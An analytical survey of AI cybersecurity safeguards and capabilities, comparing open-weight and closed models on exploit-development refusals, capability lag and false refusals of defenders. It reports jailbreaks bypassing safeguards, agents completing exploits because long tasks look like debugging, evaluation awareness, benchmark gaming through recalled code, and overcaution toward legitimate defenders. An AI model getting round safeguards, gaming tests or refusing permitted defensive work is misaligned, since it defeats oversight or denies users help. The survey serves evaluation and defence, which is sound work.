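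A higher refusal rate did not mean that a model refused riskier requests more often. Three security experts scored how close each proof of concept would bring an attacker to a usable attack, and Saebo and colleagues divided the tasks into 157 lower-risk and 273 higher-risk ones. GPT-5.6 Terra refused 4% of the lower-risk requests and 13% of the higher-risk ones, the largest increase for any model. Claude Opus 4.8 refused more of the lower-risk requests (93%) than of the higher-risk ones (76%).

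The experts also found the line hard to draw. When two of them scored the same task, they put it on opposite sides about 18% of the time. Some of the models' apparent mistakes are therefore disputable, but the experts' disagreement is unlikely to explain a 17-point gap in the wrong direction.

### Why a model can refuse the question and do the task

GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious requests but none of its exploit-development tasks. The most likely reason is that the exploit-development tasks state no malicious purpose, so a model trained to refuse people who announce a crime would have no reason to refuse them. Browser makers and independent researchers also build exploits for V8, since a working exploit is the clearest evidence of how serious a flaw is. CAISI concludes that GLM-5.2's safeguards don't fully prevent it from helping with offensive tasks that aren't framed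 as overtly malicious.

The format of long tasks may also contribute. Developers can train a model to refuse using short conversations in which the harmful aim is in the user's message. In a long agent task, that message soon becomes a small part of the model's context, which is mostly code and error messages. Each step can look like ordinary debugging, even if the steps together produce an exploit.

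CAISI's two tests differ in stated purpose and format, so comparing them can't show how much each affects refusals. Giving the agent the same ExploitBench tasks with an openly criminal purpose would help separate the two effects. If GLM-5.2 then refused, its trained refusals would work in agents but depend on what users admit to. If it continued, the training would have failed to transfer from conversations to agent work.

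Saebo and colleagues ran a related test on 50 tasks, adding four kinds of legitimate background to the requests. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash barely changed its behaviour. GPT-5.6 Terra correctly refused 54.5% of risky requests without any background, but only between 20.8% and 50.6% with it. Claude Opus 5.5 still refused every risky request, but the share of safe requests it helped with fell from 53.4% to between 37.0% and 50.7%. An honest tester who explains the job may therefore get more help from GPT-5.6 Terra and less from Claude Opus 5.5. The test included no malicious backgrounds, so it leaves the question about GLM-5.2 open.

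Models may also carry out these tasks because they recognise that they are being tested. Anzen Research found that Kimi K3 was almost always aware that it was being evaluated, although the audit did not include long hacking tasks. ExploitBench is public and looks like a benchmark, and a model that thinks a task is an exercise has less reason to refuse it. One background in CyberDualEval described the work as a benchmark. This made little difference to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, but that model hardly ever refused anyway.

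*A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (Jones, Dziemian and colleagues, 2026) argues that whether a model refuses depends mostly on the surface of the request, and that models rarely check what they are attacking. The study tested eight American models on web attacks against targets in government, healthcare, power and transport.

In one setup, the targets were harmless dummy servers with the web addresses of real organisations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 Codex refused every time. In a more realistic setup, the researchers inserted vulnerable pages into real production websites. Six of the eight models refused at most 5% of the time, including Sonnet 4.5, which never refused. GPT-5.2 refused most often, at 62%.

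In 18 of 800 runs, an agent responded ideally by examining the target, recognising a real system and then refusing. The models tested are older than the ones in CyberDualEval, but several American models among them also refused or complied according to how the task looked, which makes it harder to treat GLM-5.2's behaviour as peculiar to Chinese models.

### Separating the classifier from the training

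CAISI's agent refusal test, like its single-request test, compared American models behind classifiers with GLM-5.2 without them, so it can't isolate the effect of training. But it is the right comparison for someone choosing between a commercial service and a self-hosted model, because it tests each option as they would encounter it.

The agent studies set up their comparisons in different ways:

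| Study | Open-weight models | Closed models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CAISI, refusal test | GLM-5.2 from its weights, nothing added | American, classifiers on |
| CAISI, capability tests | GLM-5.2 from its weights, nothing added | American, system-level safeguards off |
| UK AISI / CAISI | Kimi K3 | American, system-level safeguards off |
| Saebo and colleagues | Three Chinese models through outside hosts | American, providers' filters on |
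| Jones and colleagues | Nvidia's Nemotron Super 120B | Seven American models |

CAISI's capability tests show how Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 behave without their classifiers. CAISI tested versions with system-level safeguards turned off but trained refusals left in place. Both models scored well above GLM-5.2 on the full set of ExploitBench tasks, which they could not have done if they had refused most of the work. Training alone therefore did not stop these American models from developing exploits either, and most of their protection against this use presumably comes from the classifiers.

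CyberDualEval supports the same conclusion. Every refusal by Claude Opus 4.8 came from the provider's filter. The model had used nearly 250,000 tokens on average before the filter stopped it, so it had evidently been working on the task rather than refusing it. Across all seven closed models, only 28 refusals came from the models themselves.

However, those 28 refusals are not a fair measure of the models' training, because a model cannot refuse a request that a filter has already stopped. GPT-6 Astra's refusals were immediate in 863 of 865 cases, so they are almost no evidence of what Astra would do without a filter. In most of the phases where no filter intervened, the agent was only analysing code, which a sensible model should agree to do.

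Agents can also refuse because of their training. In the study by Jones and colleagues, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 explained their refusals, citing the main American computer crime law and noting that the address belonged to a real website. A filter would normally return a standard notice instead. The two models seem to have learned to avoid attacking named organisations, so a task involving a copy of V8 on a test machine would not trigger that caution.

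Developers may also train a model differently depending on what other safeguards it will have. A company with a good classifier can let its model be more helpful, since the classifier will catch much of the misuse. If the company planned to publish the weights, it might train the model to refuse more. Testing Claude with its classifier off therefore shows the effect of Claude's training alone, but not how Anthropic would have trained an open-weight model.

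### The missing Western comparison

The obvious control is a Western open-weight model, which, like GLM-5.2, would have no surrounding system. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published refusal results for Western and Chinese open-weight models on the same long hacking tasks. CyberDualEval includes no Western open-weight model, and the safeguard findings from CAISI and UK AISI on self-hosted agents concern Chinese models.

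Jones and colleagues come closest, with Nemotron Super 120B. It refused only 3% of the tasks on dummy servers with real addresses, far fewer than most of the closed models. But it was poor at agent work and often issued malformed commands or stopped early. This makes its low refusal rate hard to interpret, because a model that doesn't get far enough into a task to understand it has fewer occasions to refuse.

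The study also includes no Chinese models for comparison. The researchers left them out because the targets were American infrastructure, and they thought it was unclear how a foreign model should behave towards American systems, or an American model towards foreign ones.

Ubicloud compared Nemotron 3 Ultra with DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6 using single requests, so its results don't show how the models behave as agents on long hacking tasks. GLM-5.2's results show that responses to single requests can be a poor guide to an agent's behaviour.

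A proper control needs a Western model that can do the 10 ExploitBench tasks. Amazon's newly released Ergo is a much better candidate than Nemotron because it is strong at software engineering. If Ergo worked through them without refusing, the lack of a classifier would be enough to explain GLM-5.2's result. If it refused often, that would be evidence that training choices matter, although comparing one model from each country would still give better evidence about Amazon and Z.ai than about America and China.

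Evaluators could also run the same tasks through Z.ai's own service, with whatever screening it has, and compare the results with those from the downloaded weights.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3

Researchers have independently tested Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards, but no one has published a test of whether it refuses harmful tasks when working as an agent. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026), written for FAR.AI, reports that the model answered 0.3% of direct harmful requests about chemical, biological and cyber attacks. With a simple jailbreak that worked across all three subjects, it gave harmful help on up to 99.4% of requests.

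The 0.3% is impressive for an open-weight model, but GLM-5.2 also looked cautious when asked directly and still accepted exploit-development tasks. K3.1 Pro could well accept the same tasks.

Testing it as an agent would be more complicated than testing K3, because a message count would not measure the reduction in offensive ability that AsiaOne reported. Evaluators would have to report both refusals and task results. Ideally, they would also compare these with K3's to see how much ability Moonshot had removed.

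*China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* reports Z.ai's claim that it trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious tasks. The model refused nothing in CyberDualEval, but this does not necessarily contradict the claim, because the tasks stated no malicious purpose. Saebo and colleagues accessed GLM-5.3 through OpenRouter, so Z.ai's own request screening may not have been in place.

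Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against "safeguarded Claude models". This comparison comes from a competitor and has the same weakness as CAISI's. But the GLM-5.3 result alone shows that even when the model's training leads it to refuse, an attacker can often get past the refusal with little effort.

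## Tests of what the models can do when they comply

Refusals matter only for tasks that a model is able to do. To measure ability, evaluators give models hacking problems with checkable solutions. Closed models are usually tested with their system-level safeguards switched off.

Evaluators often express the results of these tests as a capability lag, the time between the release of a closed model and the release of an open-weight model that performs as well. The lag gives defenders with access to the best closed models time to find and fix weaknesses before anyone can download a comparable model and run it without safeguards.

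### UK AISI's estimate of the lag

In July 2026, UK AISI put the lag at 4 to 7 months. Its internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had found a lag of 6 to 10 months.

The estimate comes from two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 narrow tasks, each testing a specific skill, such as attacking a web application or breaking weak cryptography. Of these, 18 suit people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 suit those with one to three years in the field, 19 suit those with three to ten years, and 8 are for experts. Each attempt had a limit of 2.5 million tokens. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, from February, at all four difficulty levels. DeepSeek V4-Pro was comparable to Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released five months earlier.

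The second kind of test uses cyber ranges. On The Last Ones, the simulated company network, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older than V4-Pro and had not been among the best closed models at hacking. The upper figure of seven months therefore applies only to GLM-5.2, because V4-Pro was further behind on this test.

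UK AISI gives the range results less weight because it has few ranges. The results are also harder to interpret, since a model that stalls may be unable to get past a particular defence or may have lost track of a long plan.

UK AISI did little to tune its setup for the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. A more serious limitation is that the closed models GLM-5.2 matched were released before April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had seen. A four-month lag behind a February model is weak evidence of how long open-weight models would take to match the April ones.

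### How far Kimi K3 gets

Attackers build an exploit in stages, and many benchmarks stop at an early one. Lee and Brumley (2026) criticise earlier tests for treating a crash as a successful exploit. Their benchmark, *ExploitBench*, has 16 flags that a model can earn, from reaching the flawed code to making the target run any code the attacker chooses (arbitrary code execution). An automatic check runs each submission and records what it achieved, so a model gets no credit for describing an exploit that doesn't work.

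The usual score is the share of flags earned over 41 tasks, so a model can get a respectable score without completing an exploit. UK AISI / CAISI gave Kimi K3 32% and GLM-5.2 24%, but K3 didn't achieve code execution on any of the tasks. The most capable models achieved it on an average of 20. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the leading American models' average score as 76% and reports that GLM-5.2 didn't achieve code execution either. K3's lead over GLM-5.2 therefore came entirely from the earlier stages.

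Those stages still have some value. A tester can sometimes convince a client to fix a flaw by showing that it crashes the program, whereas an intruder usually needs to use the flaw to gain control.

On The Last Ones, a 32-step attack, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the whole attack. K3 completed it in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven. The Wilson formula gives a range of about 2% to 40% for K3's true success rate, so the result shows that K3 can complete the attack but not how often.

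UK AISI / CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks without human help once someone has given it a way in. The simulated network differs from a real one in several ways:

- It has no active defenders who could notice the intruder and respond.
- It lacks defensive software of the kind companies install to detect or stop attacks.
- The agent pays no penalty for actions that would set off security alerts.
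- The designers deliberately built in a route from the first machine to the last.

All four make the attack easier than it would be against a well-run company. A clumsy agent can keep trying things on this network, but its failed attempts might get it caught on a real network.

### CAISI's scoring formula

Evaluators rarely give every model the same tests, which makes it difficult to say how far apart two models are. CAISI deals with this by using item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. It treats models as students and tasks as questions, then estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each task from the whole table of results. The probability that model $i$ solves task $j$ is

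$$p_{ij}=\sigma(\theta_i-\delta_j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\delta_j)}}$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the model's ability and $\delta_j$ is the task's difficulty. When they are equal, the model has a 50% chance of success. The function $\sigma$ keeps the probability between 0 and 1, however large the difference between ability and difficulty.

The formula is simpler in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

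$$\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}}=e^{\theta_i-\delta_j}$$

CAISI reports a model's ability on a scale like the one used for chess ratings. Each 400-point increase multiplies the model's odds of solving any given task by ten.

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving a task. Its odds are 0.20 / 0.80, or 0.25. For a model rated 400 points higher, the odds are 2.5, and the chance of success is 2.5 / 3.5, or about 71%. The same 400 points make a very different amount of difference on easier and harder tasks:

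| Weaker model's chance | Chance for a model 400 points higher |
| --- | --- |
| 1% | 9% |
| 20% | 71% |
| 50% | 91% |
| 90% | 99% |

The Decoder mistakenly describes 400 points as a tenfold increase in the probability of solving a task. That would turn a 20% chance into a 200% chance, which is impossible.

In a May 2026 evaluation, CAISI (2026) rated DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 overall and GPT-5.5 at 1260. These ratings cover science, mathematics, reasoning and software engineering as well as hacking. The 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 14 times V4 Pro's, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 78% of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves 20% of the time. CAISI estimated that V4 Pro lags by eight months overall. The benchmarks DeepSeek chose implied a lag of only two months, which is a good reason to be careful with developers' figures.

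The formula assumes that a single number can describe a model's ability, which isn't very accurate for hacking skills. CAISI published these cyber scores with its July assessment of GLM-5.2. CTF-Archive consists of "capture the flag" problems, hacking puzzles in which the solver must recover hidden text.

| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive Diamond |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos Preview | 57.2% ± 1.1 | 65.6% ± 2.8 |
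| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% ± 1.1 | 70.5% ± 2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% ± 1.1 | 48.4% ± 3.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% ± 0.9 | 39.3% ± 2.9 |

GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.8 by 22 points on the puzzles but by less than three on the exploits. Mythos Preview was well ahead of GPT-5.5 on the exploits and no better on the puzzles. A single rating averages out such differences, so it depends on which benchmarks it includes. CAISI estimated Kimi K3's cyber rating from ExploitBench alone, so it gives that rating wider error bars.

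### GLM-5.3's improvement

The results for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 were soon out of date. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August 2026, and according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), it scored 84.5% on the CyberGym benchmark in Z.ai's own tests, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It came behind both on ExploitBench. The two results are compatible because, as Lee and Brumley point out, CyberGym mainly tests whether a model can reproduce a known flaw by crashing the program.

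Japan's AI Safety Institute then ran all 41 ExploitBench tasks. *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 3.8% on the first attempt, far below its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and submitted nothing for grading on 32 tasks. After the institute changed three settings that controlled how the test software handled the model's reasoning, GLM-5.3 scored 52.1%. GLM-5.2 scored 21.0% with the same changes, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 32.6% in the comparison run.

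An evaluator who stopped after the first run would have reported that GLM-5.3 was almost harmless. A low score for an open-weight model can result from a fault in the setup, and evaluators are unlikely to find the fault without checking the transcripts.

GLM-5.3 achieved code execution on seven of the 41 tasks. The Japanese institute gave the model a score of 8.34 out of 16, allowing one attempt at each task. CAISI published a higher score of about 9.8, but it counted the best of three attempts.

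GLM-5.3's average score was close to the 57.2% that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview. The gap in completed exploits was much larger, since Lee and Brumley found that Mythos Preview achieved code execution on 18 tasks. The two models were closer in Anthropic's own tests, where GLM-5.3 had a 12% success rate in developing working attacks and Mythos had 14%, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Anthropic has a commercial interest in warning about a rival's unguarded model, although it gains nothing by making its own look less exceptional.

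The Japanese institute adds that ExploitBench runs V8 outside the browser, without the other protections an attacker would have to defeat. The flaws are also public, so a model's training data may include fixes or exploits for them.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested GLM-5.3 against complete browsers. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that the model produced working exploits for all six Firefox versions tested, using security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. Each exploit cost about $1,000 in computing. Similar attempts on Chrome failed after about $100,000 of spending.

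The $1,000 excludes most of what Epoch AI spent on the Firefox research, which came to over $100,000 including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment. A criminal group starting from nothing would have some of the same costs, but would pay them only once. The researchers reported the further flaw used in the latest exploits to Mozilla, which fixed it in October.

### Attack scenarios and private vulnerabilities

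Irregular, an AI security company, uses tests that put more emphasis on planning. Its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes three sets of tasks. Kimi K3 did well on the first, a set of short technical problems. In the second, CyScenarioBench, an agent has to carry an attack through several dependent stages, and Kimi K3 became the first open-weight model to complete a scenario. On the third, open-ended searches for flaws in real targets, it made progress but had no confirmed success.

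GLM-5.2 had often completed the early stages of Irregular's scenarios but never a whole one. Irregular attributes K3's improvement mainly to reliability. K3 kept track of what it had already gained, interpreted tool output correctly and recovered from failed approaches. It still lagged behind the best closed models, and Irregular thinks the remaining gap is due less to security knowledge than to the ability to keep a long operation on course.

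At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model had scored zero on CyScenarioBench. By October 2026, GLM-5.3 had completed 3 of 13 scenarios at least once, while GPT-6 Astra had completed 9 of 10 in a separate assessment, AsiaOne reports. The two sets of scenarios weren't identical, so the gap is approximate. "At least once" is also a generous standard, because a model that succeeds in one of many runs gets the same credit as one that succeeds every time.

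Irregular tested whether GLM-5.3 could find flaws that researchers had planted in open-source software. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model used code reconstructed from memory in roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. A model that remembers the original code can spot what has changed without understanding why the change is dangerous, and cutting off its internet access doesn't prevent this. Irregular has seen closed models do the same, so recall probably inflates the scores of both open and closed models, though perhaps not equally.

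One way around this is to use flaws that have never been public. Noah Lebovic, who writes the Dual Use blog, built ten penetration-testing scenarios from vulnerabilities that Lebovic and colleagues had found, including an account takeover at a large American bank. Each model had to find and exploit the flaw without help, within budgets of 5 million and 25 million tokens.

*Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) reported in April that GLM-5.1 outperformed Claude Opus 4.6 on these scenarios. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 did better than GLM-5.1. A small Qwen model that can run on a laptop when compressed also beat Opus 4.6 in some scenarios. Lebovic cautions that the scenarios don't represent everything a model can do and that the small Qwen is no substitute for Opus. With only ten scenarios, one lucky discovery can shift a model's average by up to ten points,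 so small differences in the ranking aren't reliable.

Lebovic (2026), in *DeepSeek v4 thinks different, which increases open-weight hacking capabilities*, also considered a tester who uses two models. DeepSeek V4 Pro was weaker than GLM-5.1 but approached the scenarios differently. Taking the better result in each scenario gave a combined score that matched Opus 4.7.

Some of this improvement would come from having two attempts, because any model whose results vary between runs will look better if the evaluator keeps the best of two. A fairer test of Lebovic's explanation would compare the pair with two runs of GLM-5.1. But an attacker or a tester benefits from the second attempt either way, so benchmarks that test one model at a time may understate what people can do with several cheap ones.

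### Cost per run

Open-weight models are often much cheaper to run. UK AISI calculated what 100 million tokens on a cyber range would cost at the developers' advertised prices, and compared the average cost of narrow tasks that both models in a pair solved every time:

| Open-weight model | Cost of a range run | Cost per solved task | Closed model compared | Cost of a range run | Cost per solved task |
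| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.2 | $46 | $6.12 | Opus 4.6 | $85 | $15.17 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | $0.28 | Opus 4.5 | $85 | $12.50 |

UK AISI ran the open-weight models through other hosts, so its actual costs may have differed. Lebovic found a similar gap in cost. One full pass through the ten scenarios cost $3.57 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and $129.24 with Opus 4.7.

The cost of a successful attack depends on how often runs succeed as well as on the price of each run. For the price of one Opus run on the range, someone could run V4-Pro about 71 times. If each run had an independent 2% chance of success (an invented figure), the chance of at least one success in 71 runs would be about 76%. But if V4-Pro lacks a skill that one of the steps requires, every run will fail at that step. Repetition is also more practical in a simulation than on a real network, where dozens of failed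 intrusions would attract attention.

The newer models cost more to run than V4-Pro. The Japanese institute's run of GLM-5.3 on the 41 ExploitBench tasks cost an estimated $679, or about $17 per task. GLM-5.3 used more tokens on average than Opus 4.8 to reach the first stage of an exploit, but it cost $3.70 compared with $7.26 because each token was cheaper.

### Whether the lag has grown

Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported Epoch AI's October 2026 estimate that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. The gap appears to have widened slightly from UK AISI's estimate of four to seven months, mostly because the two organisations count differently.

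UK AISI measures the lag from one model's release to the other's, while Epoch AI measures it back from the present. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch AI's index of cyber ability, between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). Epoch AI's method therefore gives a lag of six to seven months as of October. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August, so UK AISI's method would give about four to five months. That agrees with NIST's estimate of around four months for the same model, which AsiaOne reports.

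Counting between releases measures how quickly Chinese developers catch up, while counting from the present measures how old the best freely available ability is. The second figure grows by a month every month until someone releases a better open-weight model.

GLM-5.3 was also far behind the newest closed models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which both scored 171, 11 points above it. Mythos Preview's lead had been only five points. GLM-5.3 had nearly caught up with the closed models of April, but closed models had since improved. Nobody can calculate the lag behind Opus 5.5 or Astra until an open-weight model matches them. Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores rest on only a few tests.

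Epoch AI's comparison also came before the planned release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. Ament and colleagues note that the model might be stronger than GLM-5.3 at exploit work, based on early benchmark data.

It is unclear whether Chinese models are weaker at hacking than at other tasks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a general lag of four months as of May 2026, shorter than the lag it gives for cybersecurity. CAISI found the reverse for GLM-5.2, which matched a closed model from December 2025 in overall ability and one from February 2026 in cyber ability.

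### The distillation hypothesis

The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3 may have done poorly on exploits because Moonshot trained it on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. Michael Kratsios, the US government's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of this practice, known as distillation. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced offensive requests, so answers collected through the public service would include plenty of programming and general knowledge but few exploits. A model trained on those answers could do well on ordinary benchmarks and still be bad at developing exploits.

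This hypothesis rests on an accusation. K3's scores are consistent with it, but one would expect similar scores from any model a few months behind the frontier. When Lee and Brumley tested eight publicly available models in May 2026, only GPT-5.5 achieved code execution, on one flaw and only through OpenAI's own command-line software. K3's failure to achieve code execution in July therefore doesn't need a special explanation.

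The release dates also weaken the accusation. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, so Fable's outputs could have influenced only the last weeks of K3's training. Moonshot could have used earlier Claude models, but that is a different accusation.

Lebovic's results are evidence against a strong version of the hypothesis, that a distilled model can never outperform its teacher. GLM-5.1 and Qwen 3.6 Plus both outperformed Opus 4.6, the model their developers had allegedly distilled. But any refusals by Opus 4.6 would have lowered its score without reflecting its skill. The results also don't rule out a weaker version, that distillation leaves gaps the developer has to fill by other means.

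GLM-5.3's ExploitBench score suggests that developers can fill such gaps quickly. It was more than double that of GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released two months earlier. Axios reports that Chinese companies are tuning their open-weight models specifically for cyber tasks. They can do this without an American model's answers, because they can automatically check whether an exploit works and reward the model each time one does.

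A direct test would divide hacking tasks into those that the alleged teacher's public service answers and those that it blocks. If K3 fell behind models of similar general ability only on the blocked tasks, the hypothesis would look much stronger. If it was equally weak on both, the classifiers probably contributed little to the weakness.

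## Studies of refusals that hinder defenders

Safeguards that block hacking requests also block some of the people who defend computer systems. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They used 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, an American contest in which student teams protect live systems from professional attackers. The students were all authorised defenders, so the researchers counted every refusal as a mistake.

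The models refused 291 requests, or 12.2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused most often (19.5%), followed by GPT-4o (10.2%) and the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B (6.6%). All three date from 2024 and none is Chinese, so these rates are a poor guide to the models now available to defenders.

Refusal rates varied more by task than by model. The models refused 43.8% of requests for help with system hardening, which means tightening a machine's settings to make it harder to break into. They refused 34.3% of requests for malware analysis, 22.7% for vulnerability assessment, 18.9% for incident response and none for log analysis. It is odd that hardening had the highest rate, since it involves little that an attacker would want.

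The label "defensive" is also debatable. One refused request was for a tool that would try default passwords on every web application on a network. A stricter evaluator might call that request dual-use, even from a student on the defending side.

### How reliable the counts are

Software counted a reply as a refusal if it contained any of a set list of phrases. Some of these phrases were apologies, but others were warnings that something was potentially malicious or could be misused. A helpful reply about a suspicious file could easily contain such a warning, so the method probably overcounted refusals for malware analysis.

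Three of the researchers checked 200 replies by hand and judged 35% of them to be refusals, whereas the software had marked 50%. Campbell and colleagues therefore describe their rates as upper bounds. However, the software marked only 12.2% of all replies as refusals, so marked replies were heavily overrepresented in the sample, and the software may not overcount refusals across all replies.

The software and the researchers agreed on 80% of the sample. Together with the two refusal rates, this means that 35 of the 100 replies the software marked as refusals were not refusals, and that it missed 5 refusals among the other 100. At the same error rates, the full set would contain about 102 false alarms and 105 missed refusals. These nearly cancel out, so the overall rate of 12.2% could be about right even if a third of the marked replies were not refusals. The comparisons between tasks are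 less reliable, because errors are probably more common in some subjects than others.

### The effect of vocabulary

The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained at least one of 11 words associated with attacks, such as "exploit" and "payload", and 11.2% of the rest. The two groups contained different requests, so some of the gap may reflect what the students asked for rather than how they worded it.

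These words can't explain most of the refusals. Judging by the published rates, only about 118 of the 2,390 requests contained one, and about seven in eight refusals were of requests that contained none.

Campbell and colleagues also tested how well different features predicted refusals. They scored each predictor by the chance that it would rank a randomly chosen refused request above a randomly chosen answered one, so guessing would score 0.5. The attack words and claims of permission together scored 0.572. Embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, scored 0.827. The researchers conclude that models refuse requests that are close in meaning to harmful ones. Defenders can't easily avoid this by choosing milder words, because their work is about attacks.

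### Claims of authorisation

Some students mentioned the competition or said they were on the defending team. Models refused 21.8% of requests with such signs of permission, compared with 11.6% of the others. Campbell and colleagues suggest that a justification may make a model more likely to classify the request as sensitive. They also suggest that models may have learned to associate claims of permission with jailbreaks, because attackers often use false ones.

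The evidence that such claims cause refusals is fairly weak. The software used to detect them also counted the word "defender", which is the name of the antivirus program built into Windows, so some of the requests it flagged may have contained no such claim.

The researchers also rewrote the refused requests without the claims and tested them again, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. The rate could not have risen, because they rewrote only requests that the models had already refused. Models sometimes answer a request they refused earlier, so part of the fall might have happened without any rewriting. Resending the original requests would have shown how much.

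The refusal rate was 50.0% for requests that contained both an attack word and a sign of permission, compared with 28.7% for those with an attack word alone. The 50.0% figure is the most striking but also the least reliable, because the published rates imply that it represents about 5 refusals out of 10 requests. By the Wilson formula, the true rate could be anywhere from 24% to 76%, so there may be no difference.

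Saebo and colleagues added legitimate backgrounds to requests and found that Claude Opus 5.5 was least helpful when the work was presented as a university assignment. The smallest drop they found, from 39 of 73 safe requests to 37, could be due to chance in a single run. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was almost unaffected, so not all models have this problem.

There is good reason not to trust these claims of permission, because attackers lose nothing by lying. A claim is evidence of honesty only if honest users are more likely than attackers to make it. To use invented figures, suppose 2% of requests are malicious, and 20% of honest users and 40% of attackers claim to have permission. Then 3.9% of the requests with a claim are malicious, compared with 1.5% of those without. Treating the claim as a bad sign would then be correct, even though 96% of the people making it would be honest.

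Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, propose that developers ignore stated purpose and judge the technical content of a request. Their framework, developed at Irregular, considers five things:

- how much of an attack the model would be carrying out
- how much harm the attack could do
- how much expertise the work requires
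- how much it could help defenders
- how often legitimate users ask for it

The main example is a request to search a company's cloud storage for files likely to contain passwords, download them and clear the activity logs. Three leading models refused or complied depending on how the request was introduced, although it asked for the same actions each time.

Judging content would make refusals more consistent, but it wouldn't help a penetration tester whose authorised work is technically identical to an attack. Linder and colleagues also acknowledge that an attacker can split a harmful task into requests that each look harmless. They recommend that developers add controls that analyse many requests together.

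### False refusals by current models

CyberDualEval gives the best available figures for current models, including Chinese ones. Saebo and colleagues count 587 of its requests as safe (430 analysis requests and 157 lower-risk requests for a proof of concept). The false refusal rates below are calculated from their published results. Where the number of safe requests a model refused is not known, the table gives the highest possible rate.

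| Model | All 587 safe requests | The 430 analysis requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44% | 24% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 28% | 1% |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | at most 2% | at most 2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | at most 1% | at most 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 0% |

The two columns show how much the rate depends on what the evaluator considers safe. GPT-6 Astra analysed almost any code but refused every request to demonstrate a flaw. An evaluator who considers all such demonstrations risky would conclude that Astra makes almost no mistakes. Opus 5.5 looks overcautious by either standard.

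The result for Opus 5.5 is surprising because Anthropic says that anyone can use its general models to look for vulnerabilities in their own code. The task setup may partly explain it. In 190 of the analysis tasks, the researchers named the files to search and asked for a structured answer that software could check. Going by the published success rates, Opus 5.5 solved about 147 of these, so it must have answered fewer than a third of the other 240. Most of those gave the agent a running copy of the vulnerable software, and interacting with running software looks more like an attack than reading code does.

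Material that an agent reads can also set off a classifier. *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program* (van de Meer, 2026) describes a September coding session in which Opus 5.5's safeguards cut off a reply and the older Opus 4.8 took over. Anthropic's classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so the trigger can be something the user has never seen. The on-screen notice said the safeguards could sometimes flag work unrelated to cybersecurity.

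A defender whose request is blocked may lose access to a better model. When Opus 5.5 complied with safe requests, it succeeded 78.1% of the time, compared with 60.3% for Opus 4.8. The three Chinese models completed the largest share of safe requests overall, 62% to 68% of those with checkable answers, because they almost never refused. But they also completed 59% to 64% of the risky ones.

*How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) found no refusals in 400 penetration-testing runs that used Claude, Gemini, Qwen and GPT-4o-mini. The study's software had labelled 91 events in the Claude runs as refusals, but all of them were overload errors from Anthropic's servers.

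CyberDualEval ran each model only once, on software with known flaws. It doesn't cover the hardening, log analysis and live incident work in the student competition. An obvious next step would be to give the students' requests to current closed and Chinese models, but nobody appears to have published such a test.

### OpenAI's trusted access scheme

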